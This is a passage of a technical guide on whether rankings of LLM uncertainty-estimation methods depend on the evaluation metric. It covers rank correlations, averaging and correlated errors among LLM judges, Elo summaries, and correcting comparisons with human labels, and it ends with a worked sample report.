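Li and colleagues compared JEV with seven other first-stage models, but only under the original labels. On RewardBench, the system that started with Skywork, a model trained to score answers, beat GPT-6 by 2.8 points, and the system that started with JEV beat it by 1.3. Relabelling moved the direct comparison between JEV and GPT-6 there by 1.7 points, more than the 1.5 points separating the two systems, so better labels could plausibly change which comes first. On JudgeBench, the Skywork system trailed GPT-6 by 6.7 points and the JEV system trailed it by 0.7. Correcting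 label errors is less likely to reverse that 6-point difference.

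## How can a study report whether its result depends on the metric?

A study can rank its methods under several kinds of metric and repeat the comparison on a random sample of answers that people have labelled. Rank correlations measure how much the order changes between metrics, and averaging over judges reduces the noise from any one judge. The study still needs the human labels because neither technique shows which order is right.

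### Comparing two rankings

The simplest check is to rank the same methods under two metrics and calculate how well the rankings agree. Spearman's correlation uses the difference dᵢ between each method's two ranks. For n methods without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / [n(n² − 1)]

Kendall's tau counts pairs of methods instead. If C pairs have the same order under both metrics and D pairs have opposite orders,

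τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Both measures equal 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones, and they average 0 for random rankings. The table shows their values for the scores of Mistral's NQ-Open answers in *The Illusion of Progress*.

| Method | Rank under ROUGE-L | Rank under the judge | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| eRank | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| EigenScore | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Perplexity | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Semantic entropy | 4 | 1 | 9 |
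| Length-normalised entropy | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| LogDet | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 16, so ρ = 1 − 96/210 = 0.54. Four of the 15 pairs reverse, so τ = (11 − 4)/15 = 0.47.

Neither value is strong evidence that the metrics agree. Six methods can be ranked in 720 possible orders, and 98 of these differ from the ROUGE-L order by four reversed pairs or fewer. A random ranking would therefore match the ROUGE-L order at least this closely about 14% of the time.

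Spearman and Kendall treat a swap at the bottom of the ranking like a swap at the top, although most readers care more about the top. Rank-biased overlap, which Ilia and Aziz used, gives more weight to the first places. If A_d is the share of methods that the two top-d lists have in common,

RBO = (1 − p) × Σ p^(d−1) × A_d, summed over d = 1, 2, 3, …

In the example, A_d is 0, 0.50, 0.67, 0.75, 1 and 1 for d from 1 to 6. A smaller p puts more weight on the top ranks. Ilia and Aziz set p to 0.9.

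The RBO sum has infinitely many terms, so a study of six methods has to decide how to treat the places after the sixth. Counting them as full agreement gives an RBO of 0.81, while rescaling the first six weights to add up to 1 gives 0.59. The 0.81 should be compared with 0.68, which two exactly opposite rankings of six methods would score by the same calculation. These values use p = 0.9, which gives the first place a tenth of the weight. Setting p to 0.5 gives it half the weight and lowers the RBO to 0.32, compared with 0.09 for opposite rankings. A study that reports RBO should therefore state p, the treatment of the last places and the lowest possible value.

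All three measures ignore the size of the gaps between methods. In a resampling test, Ilia and Aziz gave two methods the same rank if their average AUROCs differed by no more than 0.025. This rule avoids counting trivial swaps, but it can produce inconsistent ties. With the judge as the quality metric, EigenScore (0.669) would tie with both eRank (0.678) and length-normalised entropy (0.645), but those two differ by 0.033 and wouldn't tie.

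A clearer rule is to count a reversal only if the winner under each metric leads by a minimum amount, such as 0.02. This rule keeps three of the four reversals in the example and drops the one between perplexity and semantic entropy.

### Counting metrics by family

A correlation describes the whole ranking, but a developer usually has to choose between particular methods. To help with that choice, a study can report each method's best and worst rank across the metrics, and the share of metrics under which one method beats another.

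In the example, semantic entropy ranks between first and fourth, eRank between first and second, and perplexity between third and fifth. eRank beats EigenScore under both metrics but beats semantic entropy under only one.

The range of ranks treats all metrics as equally good. eRank has the best worst-case rank here, but only because ROUGE-L counts as much as the judge, which agreed far better with human raters. A wide range shows that a method's rank depends on the metric, but a narrow range can just mean that the metrics share a fault.

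The share of metrics under which a method wins has a similar weakness, since it depends on which metrics the researchers include. Suppose method A wins under ROUGE-1, ROUGE-L and token F1, and method B wins under AlignScore and a judge. A wins under 60% of the metrics but in only one of three metric families, because the three metrics it wins under all count shared words.

Researchers can't always tell from a metric's design which family it belongs to. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) tested how well trained probes work on new kinds of data. Its results under exact match, ROUGE-L and AlignScore were closely correlated, but a judge made one version of a probe look more robust, especially on science questions and news summaries. AlignScore therefore agreed with the overlap metrics in this study, whereas Santilli and colleagues found that it ranked methods much as their judge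 did. Researchers should therefore measure how well their metrics agree on their own study's answers before grouping them.

### Averaging over several judges

Ielanskyi and colleagues propose averaging over judges to reduce the influence of any one model, prompt or random sample. They call the procedure SP-MoJI, for selective prediction with a mixture of judges and instructions. Each of K judge runs labels all the answers, and the study calculates a separate AUROC for each set of labels J_k. The uncertainty scores u stay the same throughout:

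SP-MoJI(u) = (1/K) × Σ AUROC(u, J_k), summed over k = 1, …, K

Averaging the AUROCs is different from combining the labels first and calculating one AUROC. Suppose a method ranks four answers, P, Q, R and S, from most to least certain. Only P and Q are right, and each of three judges mislabels one answer.

| Labels from | P | Q | R | S | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Wrong | 0.67 |
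| Judge 2 | Right | Right | Wrong | Right | 0.67 |
| Judge 3 | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 1.00 |
| Majority vote | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong | 1.00 |

The three AUROCs average 0.78. The majority vote removes all three mistakes, so its AUROC is 1.00. The results differ because AUROC depends on pairs of answers, and changing one label changes several pairs and the total number of pairs.

SP-MoJI estimates how a method would score on average if the study picked one of these judges at random. Each judge's errors pull the measured AUROC towards 0.5, and averaging the scores doesn't correct this. If nine judges each flipped a random 10% of the labels, and half the answers were right, a method with a true AUROC of 0.80 would average 0.74. A majority vote of the nine would mislabel only about 0.1% of the answers and give an AUROC of almost exactly 0.80. But this advantage depends on the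 judges making different mistakes, and a vote also doesn't show how much the result varies between judges. A study can easily report both SP-MoJI and the majority-vote result.

In Ielanskyi and colleagues' tests, the standard deviation of a method's score reached 0.04 with a single judge, which is larger than many published gaps between methods. Using four judges roughly halved the standard deviation, and the benefit of more runs faded after about ten. Because the judges only had to answer yes or no, labelling all the experiments took fewer than 40 million tokens and cost about $40.

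These figures come from 14 judge runs per experiment. For each number of judges n, the researchers repeatedly drew n of the 14 scores at random, with repeats allowed, and measured how much their average varied. With this method, the standard deviation of the average has to fall in proportion to 1/√n, from 0.04 with one judge to 0.02 with four and 0.013 with ten. The figures show how precisely a study can estimate the average of these particular judges, but not whether that average is close to the scores people would give.

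The standard deviation across judges describes how much one method's score varies, but a comparison depends on the gap between two methods. Suppose four judges give method A scores of 0.70, 0.74, 0.78 and 0.82, and the same judges give method B scores of 0.68, 0.72, 0.76 and 0.80. Each method's scores span 0.12, but A leads by 0.02 with every judge. A study should calculate the gap separately for each judge and report how much it varies.

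The choice of judges affects the average too. Ielanskyi and colleagues list 16 combinations of model, prompt and temperature, 11 of which use Llama models. If each combination counted equally, Llama judges would have more than two thirds of the weight, and several of the answering models were also Llama models. Averaging within each model family first, and then across families, would prevent this imbalance.

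### Mistakes that judges share

Averaging scores over several judges doesn't remove a mistake that all of them make. Suppose method 1 has a true AUROC of 0.80 and method 2 has a true AUROC of 0.78, but every judge rejects the same long correct answers, which lowers method 1's score by 0.02 and raises method 2's by 0.02. Each judge also adds some noise of its own. As the number of judges grows, this noise averages out and the scores settle at 0.78 for method 1 and 0.80 for method 2, so adding judges makes the wrong ranking look more certain.

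Correlated errors also reduce how much each extra judge adds. If the errors of any two judges have an average correlation r, then K judges are worth about

K_eff = K / [1 + (K − 1)r]

independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on questions about whether one text follows from another. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.2 independent ones, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than about 2.6. On 51 of 1,000 questions all nine were wrong, while independent errors would have produced less than one such case. Kohli deliberately included many questions on which people disagree, which may make the judges' errors look more alike than they would be on simple factual answers.

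Better judges don't necessarily make more independent errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared judges on pairs of answers where the better one was already known. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91–93% of the pairs, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. Together they were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges, although they came from different companies. Five smaller open models, each used with two prompts, gave ten judgements whose errors had a correlation of 0.21, equivalent to 3.5 independent judges.

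Mixing strong and weak judges increased the independent information but didn't always give the most accurate majority vote. Eleven mixed judges were equivalent to 3.8 independent ones, and their majority vote was 91.5% accurate, compared with 93.3% for the three strong judges alone.

Repeated runs of one model are the least independent. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between votes from the same Qwen3 model. Mixing model families didn't make the errors independent when all the judges used the same prompt. None of these three studies tests judges on matching a short answer to a reference. A reference probably prevents some shared mistakes, but judges could still make the same mistakes on long or unusually worded answers.

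Correlated votes can also make a result look more significant than it is. With ten judges and 100 questions, a study has 1,000 verdicts but only 100 questions. Hossain and colleagues compared a test that treated every verdict as a separate observation with a test that treated each question as a single observation. In 28% of the simulated studies on one kind of question, only the first test found a significant difference. Researchers should therefore calculate confidence intervals by resampling whole questions, keeping all the verdicts on each question together.

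### Summaries over many experiments

A study with many models and datasets often needs one overall ranking. The average rank is the simplest option: rank the methods in each experiment and average each method's ranks. Ielanskyi and colleagues prefer Elo ratings, which come from chess. Every method starts with a rating of 1,000. The procedure then draws an experiment and two methods at random, and the method with the higher AUROC in that experiment wins the "game". With R_A and R_B for the current ratings, the expected result for method A is

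E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

and its rating changes by 2 × (S_A − E_A), where S_A is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Method B's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. Ielanskyi and colleagues ran 100,000 games and averaged the ratings over the last 1,000.

A rating gap of 400 points means the higher-rated method should win ten games for every one it loses. If a study compares only methods A and B, and A wins six of eight experiments, their ratings end up about 190 points apart.

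When every method takes part in every experiment, Elo ratings and average rank put the methods in the same order, apart from small random variation. A method's rank in an experiment is one more than the number of methods that beat it, so its average rank depends only on the share of comparisons it wins. Elo is more useful when some results are missing, because it can compare two methods through shared opponents. Average ranks aren't comparable if one method happened to face only weak competitors.

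Both summaries can put a method first that loses most of its direct comparisons with the runner-up. Suppose four methods take part in three experiments:

| Method | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2.00 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.67 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.67 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.67 |

B has the best average rank and would also have the highest Elo rating, although A beats B in two of the three experiments. If the study left out C and D, A would come first. Researchers could therefore change the winner by adding weak methods to the comparison, even without changing the metric.

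Neither summary shows how large the leads are, since a win by 0.001 counts as much as a win by 0.20. Averaging the scores takes the size of each lead into account, but a few datasets with large gaps can dominate the average. Ielanskyi and colleagues describe Vashurin and colleagues' benchmark as using average ranks, but the benchmark's overview charts average the PRR scores.

A single rating also hides differences between tasks, so Ielanskyi and colleagues calculated separate ratings for question answering, code, constrained text and other groups. They also included a method that gives random scores. Its high rating on models without instruction tuning showed that the real methods worked poorly there, which a ranking of the real methods alone would have hidden.

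The large number of games doesn't add evidence either. Ielanskyi and colleagues list only 26 combinations of model and dataset with correctness labels, and many share a model or dataset. Running more games shows whether the ratings have settled, but not whether new datasets would give the same order. To estimate that, a study could leave out one dataset at a time and recalculate the ratings. It should also calculate them separately for each metric family, because games decided with biased labels produce biased ratings.

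### Human labels inside the comparison

Most human checks only measure how often a metric agrees with people. Since metrics with similar agreement can rank the methods differently, Ilia and Aziz recommend also checking the comparison between methods. The researchers label a sample of answers by hand, calculate every method's AUROC with these labels, and then recalculate it on the same answers with the automatic labels.

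A study's finding about whether its result depends on the metric applies only to the task, answering model, set of methods and performance measure it used. Ilia and Aziz call it a gamble to rely on a metric because it worked in someone else's study. For example, a judge that ranked token-probability methods fairly could distort the ranking when researchers add verbalised confidence to the comparison.

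The sample of answers to label should be random. If researchers label only the answers on which two metrics disagree, they can learn which metric is right more often on those answers, but they will miss the mistakes that both metrics make. They can include extra disagreements if they weight the answers to correct for the disagreements' higher chance of selection. To compute an AUROC, they then weight each pair of answers by the product of the two answers' weights.

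Annotators should not see the uncertainty scores or the automatic labels, and they need a rule for difficult cases. Under Ilia and Aziz's guidelines, for example, annotators don't have to check extra claims in an answer unless the claims are nonsensical. Annotators who did check them would reject more long answers, so even human labels depend on such a rule.

For two methods, the useful quantities are the gap under human labels and the gap under automatic labels:

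G_human = AUROC_human(A) − AUROC_human(B)

G_auto = AUROC_auto(A) − AUROC_auto(B)

The distortion is G_auto − G_human. To get a confidence interval, the researchers draw questions from the sample at random, with repeats allowed, until they have as many as in the original sample. They recalculate both gaps and the distortion, then repeat the draw and the calculation a few thousand times. The interval is the middle 95% of the recalculated distortions. Each draw must use the same questions for both methods and both kinds of label, so that chance differences between questions partly cancel.

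Ilia and Aziz's resampling used only 20 questions per draw, which makes the results vary more than a full-sized sample would. The F1 ranges from their statistical model show how certain a metric's accuracy is, but not how certain the ranking is. They could estimate the ranking's certainty with the same model by repeatedly drawing a set of plausible true labels from it and ranking the methods for each set.

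A hundred labels are often enough to reveal a bad metric but not to separate two similar methods. With 50 right and 50 wrong answers and a moderate correlation between the methods, an AUROC gap has a margin of error of about 0.09. Reducing that margin to 0.02 would take roughly 2,000 labels. If the interval for the distortion includes zero, the study has failed to find a distortion, which doesn't show that the metric is fair. The width of the interval shows how large a distortion the study could have missed.

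Researchers can also use the human labels to test whether the metric's errors depend on an uncertainty method's scores. Among the answers that people accept, they compare how often the metric rejects those the method scores as low uncertainty and those it scores as high uncertainty. If the metric rejects 4% of the first group and 16% of the second, its errors favour that method. Researchers can make the same comparison for wrong answers that the metric accepts. A difference between methods in these rates is a warning sign even if the metric agrees well with people overall.

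### Correcting the scores with human labels

A small human sample can also correct a judge's estimate of how many answers are right. Let p be the share of answers that the judge accepts, s the share of right answers that it accepts and t the share of wrong answers that it rejects. The Rogan–Gladen formula estimates the true accuracy as

(p + t − 1) / (s + t − 1)

If the judge accepts 65% of the answers, with s = 0.95 and t = 0.80, the corrected accuracy is 0.45/0.75, or 60%.

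This correction doesn't change the ranking of the uncertainty methods. All the methods score the same answers, so they share one corrected accuracy, and the formula doesn't identify which of the judge's labels are wrong. In the earlier example of two methods that tie under human labels, one wrongly rejected answer put them 0.04 apart in AUROC. If the two methods had swapped their rankings of that answer, the other method would have scored higher, but the judge's acceptance and rejection rates, and so the corrected accuracy, would have been the same.

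Even comparisons of accuracy can go wrong after such a correction. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models on biology questions with known answers, using Mistral Large as the judge. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. But when the correction used the same judge error rates for both models, it estimated that Gemma was 33 points less accurate (95% interval 19 to 49 points). Fiedler's figures imply that these error rates came from Qwen's answers. They didn't fit Gemma because the judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers.

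To correct a ranking, a study has to correct the gap between the methods. *Prediction-powered inference* is a family of techniques that combine a few human labels with many automatic ones. In Fiedler's notation, it starts from the human result and adjusts it by the difference between the judge's results on the other answers and on the human-labelled sample. Applied to an AUROC gap, this would be

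G_corrected = G_human(sample) + λ × [G_auto(other answers) − G_auto(sample)]

The number λ sets how much weight the automatic labels get. If the sample is random and reasonably large, the judge's bias is about the same in both terms in brackets, so it cancels out. The estimate is then approximately correct even if the judge's errors depend on the uncertainty scores, but a poor judge adds little precision.

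Researchers have applied the approach to other rankings. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) extends it to a measure of how many of the top search results are relevant. Adding a judge's labels to 30 human annotations reduced the standard error by 21%. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) used human-quality labels for 5% of the data to correct a ranking of language models. On hard science questions, the corrected ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.77 with the true ranking, with an interval of 0.45 to 0.89, so the ranking was still uncertain.

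*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that most such techniques assume researchers choose which answers to label without looking at earlier results. A team that keeps labelling answers until its own method is ahead would break this assumption. The savings are also limited. Kohli cites a 2025 proof by Dorner and colleagues that a judge no more capable than the model it evaluates can at best halve the number of human labels needed.

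### A sample report

The following hypothetical study compares method A, which uses token probabilities, with method B, which compares sampled answers. The researchers write down their choices before calculating any AUROC, so that they can't later pick a metric that favors one method.

| Item | Choice made in advance |
|---|---|
| Answers | 2,000 trivia questions, one greedy answer each from one open model |
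| Performance measure | AUROC |
| Overlap metric | ROUGE-L F1, rouge-score 0.1.2, no stemming, right if at least 0.3 |
| Entailment judge | AlignScore-large, answer as source and reference as claim, right if at least 0.5 |
| Language-model judges | Three dated versions from three companies, none of which made the answering model |
| Judge settings | Temperature 0, one call each, full prompt in the appendix |
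| Refusals | Wrong under every metric |
| Baselines | Answer length and random scores |
| Human sample | 300 random answers, two annotators who can't see the scores, a third for disagreements |
| Rule for the main claim | Call a method better only if the 95% interval for the corrected gap excludes zero |

The results table has one row for each metric family. A positive gap means that method A is ahead.

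| Labels | Share right | A | B | Gap, with 95% interval | Length | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 41% | 0.781 | 0.742 | +0.039 (+0.018 to +0.060) | 0.774 | 0.50 |
| AlignScore | 60% | 0.721 | 0.738 | −0.017 (−0.038 to +0.004) | 0.604 | 0.50 |
| Judges, average AUROC | 63% | 0.716 | 0.745 | −0.029 (−0.050 to −0.008) | 0.598 | 0.50 |
| People, 300 answers | 65% | 0.722 | 0.741 | −0.019 (−0.074 to +0.036) | 0.590 | 0.50 |

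Method A beats B in one of the three families of automatic metrics. B does better under each of the three judges, with gaps of −0.034, −0.030 and −0.023. Under ROUGE-L, answer length alone scores almost as well as A and better than B, which suggests that A's lead there comes largely from length.

On the 300 human-labelled answers, ROUGE-L gives a gap of +0.045, so it distorts the comparison by 0.064 in A's favour (0.020 to 0.108). The judges give a gap of −0.024, a distortion of only 0.005 in B's favour, with an interval from 0.030 in B's favour to 0.020 in A's. On the other 1,700 answers, the judges' gap is −0.030. With λ = 1, the corrected gap is

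−0.019 + (−0.030 + 0.024) = −0.025

with an interval from −0.059 to +0.009. This is narrower than the interval from the human labels alone, but it still includes zero. Under the rule set in advance, the researchers can't call B better, even though the judges' interval excludes zero. They could word their conclusion like this:

> The ranking of the two methods depends on the metric. Method A scores higher under ROUGE-L, but comparison with human labels shows that ROUGE-L is biased towards it here. Method B scores higher under all three language-model judges. After correction with human labels, B is ahead by an estimated 0.025, but the data are also consistent with no difference or a small lead for A, so we do not claim that either method is better. The results apply to short factual answers from one model.
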